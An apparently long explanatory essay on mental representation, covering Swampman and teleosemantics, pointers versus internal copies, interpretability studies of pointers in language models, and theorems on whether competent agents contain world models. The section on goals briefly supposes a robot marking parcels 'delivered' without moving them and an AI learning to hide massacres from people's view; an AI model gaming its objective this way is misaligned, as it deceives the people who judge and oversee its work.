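Demski also considers the rival idea that meaning depends on the best overall fit, as if one slid a transparent map over the ground until as much as possible lined up. Any features that still didn't match would represent false beliefs. He objects that this would count accidental matches as meaningful, and that a set of beliefs can be too inaccurate to fit its own subject best. For example, a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes they are in London may have a detailed mental map of their surroundings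 that is entirely wrong. A defender could reply that years of more accurate beliefs determine what the map is about, but Demski doubts that they must outweigh the errors.

Best fit also makes the meaning of each part of a map depend on all the other parts. Suppose someone writes a love letter on a street map. The words don't match any streets, but they are not mistakes about the town. Demski's account easily explains this, because the writer chose the words to express something else.

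### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a purely accidental collision of particles produced an exact physical duplicate of him. In the usual telling, this happens when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman talks and acts just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. The story gives rise to an argument against teleosemantics:

1. If teleosemantics is true, a state has content only if it has the right kind of history.
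2. When Swampman first appears, his states have no such history.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, Swampman has no thoughts when he first appears.
4. But Swampman does have thoughts when he first appears.
5. So teleosemantics is false.

The argument is valid, and the Swampman story stipulates premise 2, so most of the debate concerns premise 4. That premise requires only that Swampman can think, for example, that the water he is standing in is wet. He need not have all of Davidson's thoughts, since everyone agrees that he can't remember Davidson's past as his own. Moral intuitions also support the premise. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat if they had no beliefs or plans.

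Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), replies that teleosemantics is a discovery about the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O. People first recognised water as the colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists later found out what plays that role. A different liquid could have played it, but that is no objection to the chemistry. Similarly, people recognise beliefs and desires by their role in producing behaviour, and in the actual world the states that play this role have a history of selection. Swampman's states play the role but lack the history. Papineau thinks moral concern follows the role, so Swampman would deserve it. Whether he has "beliefs" depends on whether the word refers to the role or to the states that actually play it, and neither answer threatens the theory. The theory would be refuted if many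 creatures like Swampman actually existed, but none do.

In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) argues that teleosemanticists can't dismiss the objection on the ground that Swampman is fictitious, and offers a version that needs no fictitious creature. Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with water. Being made of H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a state's history doesn't explain its present effects in this way, because those depend on its physical make-up, which Swampman's states share. Papineau replies in his 2022 paper that a shared history can still unify representations as a natural kind. He concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that analysing representation using functions with no historical basis can be productive. The dispute is therefore about whether the nature of a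 kind has to explain what its members do now.

Shea accepts that simple swamp systems have no content at first, and argues that this is the right result. He imagines two devices that form by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. Suppose an accident then makes Catcher behave like Misser. Catcher might now be failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one, and its present workings don't determine which, so there is not yet any success or failure for content to explain. Once feedback has reinforced catching, however, dropping an object is a failure. A swamp system that learns would therefore soon acquire content, whereas a theory that relied only on evolution would give it none even after a lifetime of learning. Shea's theory does not cover conscious thoughts, so a human Swampman might have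 those from the start.

Demski's follow-up post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, presents the problem as a choice between two senses of "optimised". In the historical sense, something is optimised if an optimising process produced it. In the structural sense, something is optimised if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it serves a purpose, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming a desire to win. The structural sense gives Swampman's thoughts meaning immediately, but Demski admits that it would also give meaning to gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2", as some will at some moment somewhere in the universe. The historical sense avoids that result but makes Swampman's first thoughts meaningless, although his brain would soon start to optimise them. Demski regards both options as reasonable.

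James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, suggested a way to include Swampman without also including the gas. Swampman's brain contains producers and consumers that play the right causal roles, but no mechanism in the gas produces or uses the pattern. This separates Swampman from the gas, but Catcher and Misser both contain producers and consumers, so causal roles alone may not determine what counts as an error.

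### One set of weights, three histories

Exact duplicates are common among machines. Suppose three delivery robots have neural networks with identical weights. The first network learned its weights from the time its robot lost at doors, an engineer copied those weights into the second, and a faulty chip set the third network's weights at random and happened to produce the same values. This last case is as far-fetched as Swampman, since even ten weights of eight bits each have 2⁸⁰ possible settings, or about 10²⁴. All three robots stop at the same doors and the same wardrobes.

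In Demski's structural sense, the states of all three networks have the same meaning. On a historical theory, the first network's states get their content from learning. The second network plausibly inherits that content, because it has its weights only because of how they performed in the first, much as a young beaver dives because diving saved its ancestors. The third network starts with no content and might never acquire any. Unlike Swampman, it can't go on learning if its weights are fixed, since feedback can't reinforce anything it does. An engineer might keep the third robot because it stops at the right doors, but that would seem to give it only a derived function.

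A historical theory therefore implies that researchers cannot always tell what a network's states mean from its activations and outputs alone, and sometimes also need to know where its weights came from. How far back they need to look is a further question. Demski traces a language model's optimisation to the training algorithm, then to the people who optimised that algorithm, and finally to human evolution, but sees no need to make meaning depend on the whole chain.

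## Internal copies and pointers

The delivery robot's floor plan and its memory slot for "the door in front of me" both help it get through doorways. The floor plan is an internal copy, a stored structure that mirrors features of the environment and that the robot can consult when those features are absent. The slot is a pointer, which picks out a door and gives the rest of the program access to it without describing it.

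Internal copies usually take more storage than pointers. Suppose a robot works in a building with 200 doors. A list of which doors are open takes 200 bits, and more if it includes their colours and widths. A pointer to the door in front of the robot takes only 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 things, and stays the same size however much there is to know about the door. But the robot can use the list in its charging bay to plan a route around closed doors, while the pointer is useless there because no door is in front of the robot.

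Copies also become outdated. Suppose each door has a 10 per cent chance of changing between open and closed in any hour. If the list is correct at nine in the morning, each entry has a 90 per cent chance of being right at ten, which is as good as the robot's sensor. The chance falls to about 76 per cent by noon and about 55 per cent by seven in the evening. The sensor is still right 90 per cent of the time about whichever door the slot picks out. For features that never change, such as the positions of the walls, checking again with the sensor has no such advantage.

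A copy fails when it describes something falsely, as when an open door is listed as "closed". The slot describes nothing, so it cannot be false in this way. It fails when there is nothing for it to point to, for example if the robot sends the command to open while facing a blank wall. It can also point to the wrong thing, as when the robot turns just before sending the command and opens the door of the next office.

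### Addresses in a computer

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and each cell's number is its address. A pointer is a cell that contains the address of another cell. To dereference the pointer, a program reads the address and goes to the cell with that number. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, explain the benefit using a video game in which bees chase a penguin. With ordinary numbers in place of binary ones, part of the game's memory looks like this:

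| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label "the bee chasing me" |
| 1 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 5 | Bee A's weight, speed and number of stripes |
| 8, 9, 10 | Bee B's weight, speed and number of stripes |

Cell 1 is the pointer. When bee B overtakes bee A, the program changes the 3 to an 8, and everything it does about "the bee chasing me" now applies to bee B. Without a pointer, it would have to copy all of bee B's properties into the cells that held bee A's. But if the program deletes bee A and reuses cells 3 to 5 for a tree, a pointer that still contains 3 will lead it to facts about the tree, and it can't detect the mistake from the number 3 alone.

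"The bee chasing me" picks out a bee by its relation to the penguin. Ballard and colleagues call strategies that use such pointers deictic, from a word for pointing, and credit the idea to the AI researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman. The robot's slot is also deictic, so one rule for opening the door in front of the robot works for every door in the building.

With deictic pointers, a task can require very little memory. In an example of Chapman's, a program copies a tower of coloured blocks of any height using three pointers, which mark its place in the original tower, its place in the copy and the block it is moving. But one pointer can be too few. Ballard and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned to pick up a green block that had another block on top of it. If the robot could look at only one block at a time, it couldn't tell what to do when it saw a blue block, because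 it should pick the block up if it was on the stack but leave it alone if it was already on the table. A second pointer, which could stay on one block while the robot looked at another, solved the problem.

### Looking again instead of remembering

To find out whether people use this strategy, Ballard and colleagues asked seven people to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen as quickly as possible. The participants used a mouse to move blocks from a supply area to a work area while the researchers recorded their eye movements. Someone who memorised two blocks at a time, as most people easily can, would need to look at the pattern four times, but participants sometimes looked 18 times. Most often, they looked at the pattern, picked up a block of the right colour, looked at the pattern again and put the block down. This took about 3 seconds per block, compared with 1.5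 seconds when they remembered both the colour and the position.

Remembering seems to take people more effort than looking. When the researchers moved the pattern and the work area 70 degrees apart, so that each look took more effort, the number of looks fell from 1.3 per block to 1.0. It fell to 0.7 when all the blocks were the same colour. This second result is evidence that people weren't looking only because their eyes had spare time while their hands caught up, since they would have had just as much spare time with blocks of one colour.

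In another experiment, the computer sometimes changed the colour of a block in the pattern while the person's eyes were moving towards it. If the person was about to copy that block but had not yet picked up a matching one, the change added only 50 milliseconds to the time they spent looking at the pattern. If they were already holding a matching block, it added 129 milliseconds. This suggests that people remembered a block's colour only while they needed it, and that they combine pointers with very small, short-lived copies, such as a single colour. The experiment had only three participants, but the result agrees with the pattern of looks in the main experiment.

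Keeping so little in memory makes it easy to miss changes. *Thinking Outside the Brain* (Spivey, Richardson and Fitneva, 2004) describes an experiment in which a stranger asked passers-by for directions. During the conversation, two men carried a door between the stranger and the passer-by, and one of the men swapped places with the stranger behind it. Only about half of the passers-by noticed that they were talking to someone else. A pointer to "the person I'm talking to" still refers to the right person after the swap, but noticing the swap requires a stored description of the first person to compare with the second.

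A person's gaze is one pointer, but people can also keep track of several things without moving their eyes. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn showed this with a task in which eight identical circles appear on a screen, four of them flash, and then all eight move about at random for ten seconds. Observers can pick out the original four with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Pylyshyn and his colleagues estimated that if people did this by moving their attention from circle to circle and memorising the latest positions, their accuracy would be about 35 per cent. Pylyshyn concluded that the visual system has four or five "visual indexes", pointers that stay attached to objects as they move. People often don't notice when an object they are tracking changes colour or shape, as one would expect if the index does not describe it. A visual index follows the same object, unlike the robot's slot, which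 switches to a new door when the robot turns.

People also look at places where there is nothing left to see. In an experiment by Spivey and Geng, four coloured shapes appeared in the corners of a screen, one disappeared, and participants had to recall its colour or which way it tilted. On as many as half of the trials, they looked at the empty corner while working out the answer, although they could tell without looking that it was empty. In another study, four people on a screen each stated a fact from a different corner and then disappeared. When participants later judged a statement about one of the facts, they were twice as likely to look at the corner where that fact had been stated as at any other. Looking did not make their answers more accurate in either study.

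Spivey and colleagues interpret these looks as automatic attempts to follow a pointer to information that is no longer there. Alternatively, people may store the location as part of an internal copy of what happened, and recalling it may draw their eyes there. Looking did not improve accuracy, which fits both explanations, so the block-copying task is better evidence for pointers because its participants needed the information they got by looking. Spivey and colleagues also note that a pointer is useless without a label indicating when and why to follow it, just as a string tied round a finger doesn't help someone who has forgotten what it was for.

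### The case against a little world in the head

Agre (1988), in *Writing and Representation*, argued that AI researchers relied far too much on internal copies of the world. Philosophers had long made fun of the homunculus, a little person in the head who looks at mental pictures. Agre thought the little world this person would live in deserved as much suspicion, and named it the "orbiculus". He objected that programs with detailed world models needed either very restrictive assumptions or impractically long calculations. He also doubted that people had such models. He had taken apart and reassembled several derailleurs (bicycle gear changers), but found that he couldn't list the parts or work out how they shifted the chain without one in front of him. One could reply that he had once had a complete model and it had decayed, but he thought this merely protected the theory from contrary evidence.

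The example shows that people's internal copies can be sketchy, but not that people lack them. Agre admits to having "the rough idea" of a derailleur, and the rat's place cells seem to help it plan about places where it is not. Agre also doesn't think brains contain pointers like a computer's, which can lead to any cell in memory, because a brain can't connect everything to everything else. Ballard and colleagues reply that the brain still needs some way to switch quickly between things, and that eye movements provide one. When the eyes move, the same neurons receive information from a different object without any rewiring.

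### Which place, and what about it

A copy alone doesn't determine which of two matching places it depicts. Agre once followed a friend's written directions, which said to take the middle branch of a three-way fork and look for the first house on the left, with a white Honda parked nearby. He found a house on the left with a white Honda outside, but it was on the wrong road. Similarly, the robot's plan of the third floor fits the identical fourth floor, and extra detail doesn't help if the floors share it. A label reading "third floor" helps only if something connects the label to the third floor. A pointer alone can connect the robot to one particular door, but it contains nothing about the door that could be true or false.

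The philosopher John Perry illustrated the gap in 1979 with a writer who gets lost in the wilderness described in the writer's own hiking guide. The writer knows that the best way out is the Mt. Tallac trail, and is looking at it, but stands still until thinking that *this* is the Mt. Tallac trail. More description might have helped the writer reach this thought, but could not have replaced it. The robot likewise needs a "you are here" marker to connect an entry in its plan to the room around it. If the marker is in the wrong place, the robot will go to the wrong room even if the plan is perfect.

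Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, builds a theory of content on this division of labour. A state can be true or false only if it picks something out and attributes a property to it. The name "Johnny" and the phrase "has green hair" are neither true nor false on their own, but "Johnny has green hair" is one or the other. A single vehicle can do both jobs. When a ship flies a yellow flag as a sign of yellow fever, the colour indicates the disease and the mast indicates which ship has it. According to Collins, a perceptual state picks out whatever caused it on that occasion. The property it attributes depends on a structural correspondence between a system of internal states and a system of external properties. If there are several such correspondences, biological function determines which one fixes the attributed property.

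This accounts neatly for the person who mistakes a fox in poor light for a dog. The fox caused the brain state DOG, so the state is about the fox. The state attributes the property of being a dog, which the fox lacks, so it is false. Theories based only on tracking had difficulty with this case because they used one relation to determine both what the state was about and what it attributed. However, Collins must still rely on biological function to explain why the property is *dog* and not *dog or fox in poor light*, which raises the existing difficulties of teleosemantics. Collins also has to explain why the relevant cause is the fox and not the light or the retinal image.

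Causal history can also pick out the wrong place. Suppose an engineer copies the third-floor plan into a robot on the fourth floor, and builders then wall up a doorway on the fourth. The plan came from the third floor and is still correct about it. But if the robot runs into the new wall, the natural explanation is that its plan is wrong about the fourth floor. Collins could reply that the relevant state is the one that forms when the robot consults the plan, rather than the stored plan itself, and that this state includes a "you are here" marker caused by the fourth floor. This seems right, but it makes the plan's present use more important than its origin.

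A harder case is Shea's unlabelled map point, or an entry in the robot's plan for a store that neither the robot nor any surveyor has been inside. Nothing in the store caused the entry, yet the robot can plan a trip there, and whether the trip succeeds depends on that room. If the other four entries stand for their rooms, the link from the office entry is enough to pick out the store. Structure then determines what the entry stands for, whereas Collins holds that causal history does.

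A defender could answer that the plan as a whole is about the wing, because the wing caused it, and that the extra entry is part of how the plan represents the wing, as having another room beyond the office. This explains why the plan would be false if there were no such room. But once the robot sets off with a parcel for the store, its program treats that entry just like the others, so it would be odd to deny that the entry stands for a room. The better conclusion is that once causal connections have fixed what some parts of a structure stand for, the structure can pick out new things, but only where it leaves one candidate. If two unexplored rooms opened off the office, a single link to the office entry would not determine which room the new entry stood for.

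### Pointers inside language models

Language models also seem to use pointers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. In a step called attention, the model compares a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier token, the key. The more closely a key matches the query, the more information the model brings forward from that earlier token.

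In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer questions about short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for Carla and her container at the token "coffee", where they act as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the container, copies of the same marks act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the mark "second drink". This mark is another pointer, which leads to the word "coffee". The researchers call this pattern of pointer and address a lookback.

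Their best evidence comes from an intervention on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They ran the model on another story, with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then took the vector at the last token of this run and put it in the same place in the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by that stage the vector contained the answer itself. But when they did it anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either question. The vector must therefore have contained something like "the first drink", which the model used to look up the word in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 test cases.

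Order is not a reliable guide in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. They replaced the vector at the last token with one from a list in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. They designed the lists so that each type of pointer would lead to a different answer:

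| What the transferred vector picks out | Answer it would produce |
|---|---|
| The second clause | Jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The models used all three. In longer lists, made up of 20 groups of three linked items, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from nearby positions, so the pointer led to a neighbour of the right item.

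The result in the last row of the table could also be explained if the vector simply contained the answer "pie". To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues transferred vectors from lists whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the vector just before the layer at which the model retrieves its answer, but it did when they transferred the vector one layer later. So before retrieval the vector was a pointer, and the original text contained nothing for it to point to.

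These pointers lead to places in the text the model is processing. The pointer to "coffee" would lead to the same token whether the story was true or invented, and following it doesn't give the model access to coffee itself. It is a separate question whether the word connects the model to coffee, perhaps by borrowing its reference from the people who wrote the training text.

A language model that can operate other software also has pointers to things outside its text. Suppose such an agent is managing the parcels, and its instructions include the path of a file that lists today's deliveries. Each time the agent opens the file, the operating system follows the path and returns the current contents. If someone has deleted the file, the agent gets an error message. But once the agent has read the list, the text it is processing contains a copy, which becomes outdated as soon as someone changes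 the file. The file may itself be an outdated copy of what is in the post room. A live query to a scale or camera there gives more direct information about the parcels, but the device still has to be working properly and monitoring the right shelf.

### What an agent's goals are about

The difference between a model and the things it models also matters for goals. Suppose an engineer gives the robot the goal of making every parcel's entry read "delivered". The robot could achieve this by changing the entries without moving the parcels. To prevent this, the engineer has to specify what in the building the entries should correspond to.

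John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a general version of this difficulty. It considers an agent that acts to maximise the expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* stands for the variables in the agent's model of the world and *u* measures how much the agent values each possible state of those variables. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the agent infers them instead of observing them directly. People care about trees and other people's happiness, for example, not patterns of light on their retinas. They also care about the actual happiness of others, not just their estimate of it. The pointers problem is to find out what in the world, if anything, the latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

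Wentworth gives an example of how an AI system could go wrong by learning only from people's estimates. The system shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low if their pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no picture shows them. The system may then learn that the person prefers massacres to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model. Someone from a premodern society, for instance, might have no concept of genetic engineering.

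Some latent variables have plausible counterparts in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Other variables have no counterpart, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. People whom the agent will never meet are an intermediate case. They exist, but many have had no effect on the agent, so the causal part of Collins's theory could not explain how the agent's goals are about them. The agent can pick them out only by their relations to people and places it already knows, much as with the robot's unvisited store.

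If an AI system uses such an agent's own model to help it, the system may make bad predictions, because the model may be wrong. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables that define the agent's goals. Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the name of the problem, replied that no general method of matching models should settle this from outside, because how to handle a mismatch depends partly on what the agent wants. People already face this problem when something they value turns out not to exist. Someone who wanted ghosts to be happy, and then stopped believing in ghosts, would have to decide what they wanted now. Demski thinks an AI system should learn which ways of making such decisions people would endorse on reflection.

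## Must a competent system contain a model of its environment?

A robot could deliver parcels without a floor plan if all the offices opened onto one long corridor. It could follow the left-hand wall and leave each parcel at the door whose number matched the label. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on similar principles in the 1980s. In one, the lowest layer of control turned the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer consulted a central map. Brooks later proposed that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise his view in *General agents contain world models* as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without the need for explicit representations of the world.

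Several theorems seem to prove that a competent system must contain a model of its environment, but "model" means quite different things in them. A theorem might show that the system must contain a stored structure, which an engineer could find by opening the system up, or only that an outsider could work out facts about the environment from what the system does. Neither result would show that the system's states have underived content that can be false. The popular term "world model" doesn't settle which sense is meant. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have applied it to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

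### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A system in state *s* and a regulator taking action *r* together produce an outcome *z*. Each state of the system has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a set of probabilities *p*(*r* | *s*), one for each action in each state. The best regulators are those that minimise the entropy of the outcome, *H*(*Z*), making it as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that in the simplest of the best regulators, the action is a function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*).

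The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Shifting some probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability, would lower the entropy. But the regulator was already optimal, so this is impossible. In any given state, all the actions it ever takes must lead to the same outcome.
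2. It therefore makes no difference to the outcome if the regulator keeps just one of those actions for each state and drops the rest. What remains is a function from states to actions.

Suppose half the doors the delivery robot meets are open, and the robot can send a signal that opens a closed door and closes an open one.

| Door before | Robot sends the signal | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
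| Closed | Open | Closed |
| Open | Closed | Open |

If the robot does the same thing at every door, half the doors end up open and the entropy is 1 bit. If it signals only to closed doors, they all end up open and the entropy is 0. Its action is then a function of the door's state, and it carries 1 bit of information about that state. (A robot that signalled only to open doors would also score 0, by shutting every door. The measure rewards consistency, whether or not the result is any use.)

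Suppose that the signal opens closed doors and has no effect on open ones. A robot that signals at every door gets an entropy of 0. Its action is still a function of the door's state, because a function can assign the same action to every state. The robot therefore counts as a model of the doors, although its action carries no information about them. A robot that signals at every closed door and tosses a coin to decide whether to signal at open ones does just as well, but its action isn't a function of the door's state, so it doesn't count as a model. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex.

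This is far weaker than structural correspondence. Internal states don't appear in the theorem, so it can't imply that the regulator stores anything. An outsider also can't always learn about the system from the regulator's action, as the robot that signals at every door shows. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. Richens and colleagues object that a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a model, and this seems right.

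### Doorstops and detectives

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accommodate these agents by redefining what it means to have a model. They start with a set of good situations, each pairing a state of the agent with a state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the pair stays within this set for ever. An observer can collect such starting points into a "regulating set", which the agent and its environment never leave once in it.

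The observer can then interpret an agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with *x*. Since the agent and environment never leave the set, each new belief is true if the last one was, and the beliefs change as a reasoner's would given the same sensory input, except that the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred. This interpretation works for every good regulator, including those that Conant and Ashby had to set aside as too complex.

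It also works for a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes as the detective rules out suspects. Many of the agents from artificial life fall between the two.

The theorem is general because its conditions are weak. The observer chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is and which regulating set to use, and different choices give different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and they build on Dennett's view of interpretation. The patterns that allow an interpretation are real features of the agent's behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent has underived content.

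### Following a signal without error

Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that respond only to errors. A cow's brain, for instance, makes the body produce more heat only after the blood has cooled. However, control engineers have shown that feedback can eventually remove an error completely if the controller contains the right kind of component.

Suppose the robot must climb a ramp at 1 metre per second, and that in suitable units its speed equals the motor's force minus a drag of 1. A simple controller sets the force at nine times the current error. The robot then settles at 0.8 metres per second. The error of 0.2 can't disappear, because with no error there would be no force. A better controller adds half the current error to a running total at each step and uses the total as the force. The error halves at every step, and the total settles at 2, which is the force the robot needs.

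The running total works because it stays constant when the error is zero, just as the drag does. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved a general version for linear systems. A controller that removes the error, and keeps doing so after small changes in the system, must use feedback and contain a model of the dynamics of the signals it has to follow or cancel. The lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle* give the example of making an output follow a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance. The controller needs both a running total and an oscillator with the wave's frequency.

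The principle depends on the condition about small changes. An engineer who knew the exact drag could fix the force at 2 and do without feedback, but if the motor lost 5 per cent of its power, the robot would slow to 0.9 metres per second and stay there. The principle also doesn't apply to a controller that can tolerate an error of 0.2. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, adds that the earlier formal versions covered only rather specialised classes of system, and sets out to develop a version using only sets and functions.

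Unlike the good regulator theorem, this principle requires a structure inside the controller. It also allows for something like error. When the ramp ends, the total is still 2 although the robot now needs a force of only 1, so the robot goes too fast until feedback corrects the total. If the total has the function of matching the force that the ramp requires, it can reasonably be said to misrepresent the ramp. But that function comes from the controller's design or learning, not from the theorem, and the model is very narrow, since it captures only that the drag stays constant.

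### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a more ambitious result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can get from any state to any other. In state *s*, action *a* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always knows the current state and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the lobby and then the store, or a set of alternative sequences. A goal's depth *n* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some maximum depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, which limits its regret. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probabilities *P* with limited errors.

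The proof is a procedure for calculating these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose that a stiff door opens with probability 0.7 when the robot signals to it, and then swings shut. An outsider gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- switch on a green light, then signal to the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times; or
- switch on a red light, then signal to the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

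The robot has to choose a light before it tries the door. When *k* is 6, green has a 35 per cent chance of success and red 65 per cent. When *k* is 7, green has 62 per cent and red 38. As the outsider raises *k* from 0, the best possible robot therefore switches from red to green at 7. The outsider subtracts a half from 7, divides by the ten attempts and gets an estimate of 0.65. A robot with a δ of 0.2 would still have to switch at 7, but one with a δ of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

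In general, the error in the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal of ten attempts has a depth of 21, so for this door and a δ of 0.2 the error is at most about 0.16. With a thousand attempts, the bound falls to about 0.016. A robot with a δ of 0.9 might achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it did at least that well on goals of a thousand attempts, it would still reveal the probability to within 0.05.

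The formula gives no limit when *n* is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure could do better for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If a radio signal and a wall button work equally well, choosing the radio is optimal whether both work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. For the goals with ten attempts, however, the right light depends on the probability itself.

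Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model. They prove that the agent's policy, meaning its choices for every goal and history, determines the probabilities. An outsider can recover these from the policy, but the agent need not store them as a model. The proof uses only a small number of goals for each probability. For the stiff door, a robot could have an 11-entry table, with "red" for *k* from 0 to 6 and "green" for 7 to 10, and a routine for going back to the door. The outsider could calculate 0.65 from the table, but the robot would only look up one colour at a time. As with the table of motor settings for stickers on parcels, nothing in the robot would respond to the pattern in the entries.

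Tables soon become impractical as the number of goals grows, so a system with limited memory that succeeds at a huge variety of goals may well store something more like a model. This is a good reason to look for a model, but it isn't part of the proof. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows.

Their experiment doesn't settle this either. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of training data to 0.034 after 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment tested the recovery procedure, not whether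 an agent without an explicit model would acquire one.

The theorem also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. If the robot treated the probability as 0.5, it would choose the wrong light for some values of *k* and might no longer meet the standard of success. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure can recover an agent's possibly false estimates if we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, but this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

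### Agents with gaps in their competence

Real agents are unlikely to be equally good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and the agent is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ permits on some deep enough goal. For example, a robot that has 90 per cent of the best possible chance of completing one errand has only about 12 per cent of the best possible chance of completing 20 such errands in a row.

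They therefore look at one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices determine the transition's probability, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* when δ is small. For other transitions, its behaviour may fit a model that is wrong about the environment. This suits the delivery robot, which needs to be right about the doors on its route but not about the fire escape. However, the certification procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

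*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its light would always have at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem still holds when the agent can't observe the state fully, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so after choosing the right light the robot can succeed just as often by moving at random. It has to choose its light as if it knew the door's probability, but it never has to know its own location. Cifuentes remarks that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where everything looked the same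 would need to know nothing about how that world worked.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also allow for partial observation, but assume that the outsider can repeatedly reset the environment. The model they recover describes how the agent's observations change. For the delivery robot, this might be a model of reflected signals rather than doors, so the distance problem for theories of tracking arises here too.

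### What the surroundings can't supply

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that an agent must store something internally. Suppose the third and fourth floors look identical from the lift, but the post room is to the left on the third floor and to the right on the fourth. When the robot leaves the lift, it can't tell from what it sees which way to go. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two environments require different actions in the same observed state, and every nearly optimal policy has a good chance of passing through that state, then a nearly optimal agent's memory at that point must tend to differ between the two environments. For a perfect agent, no memory state occurs at that point in both environments.

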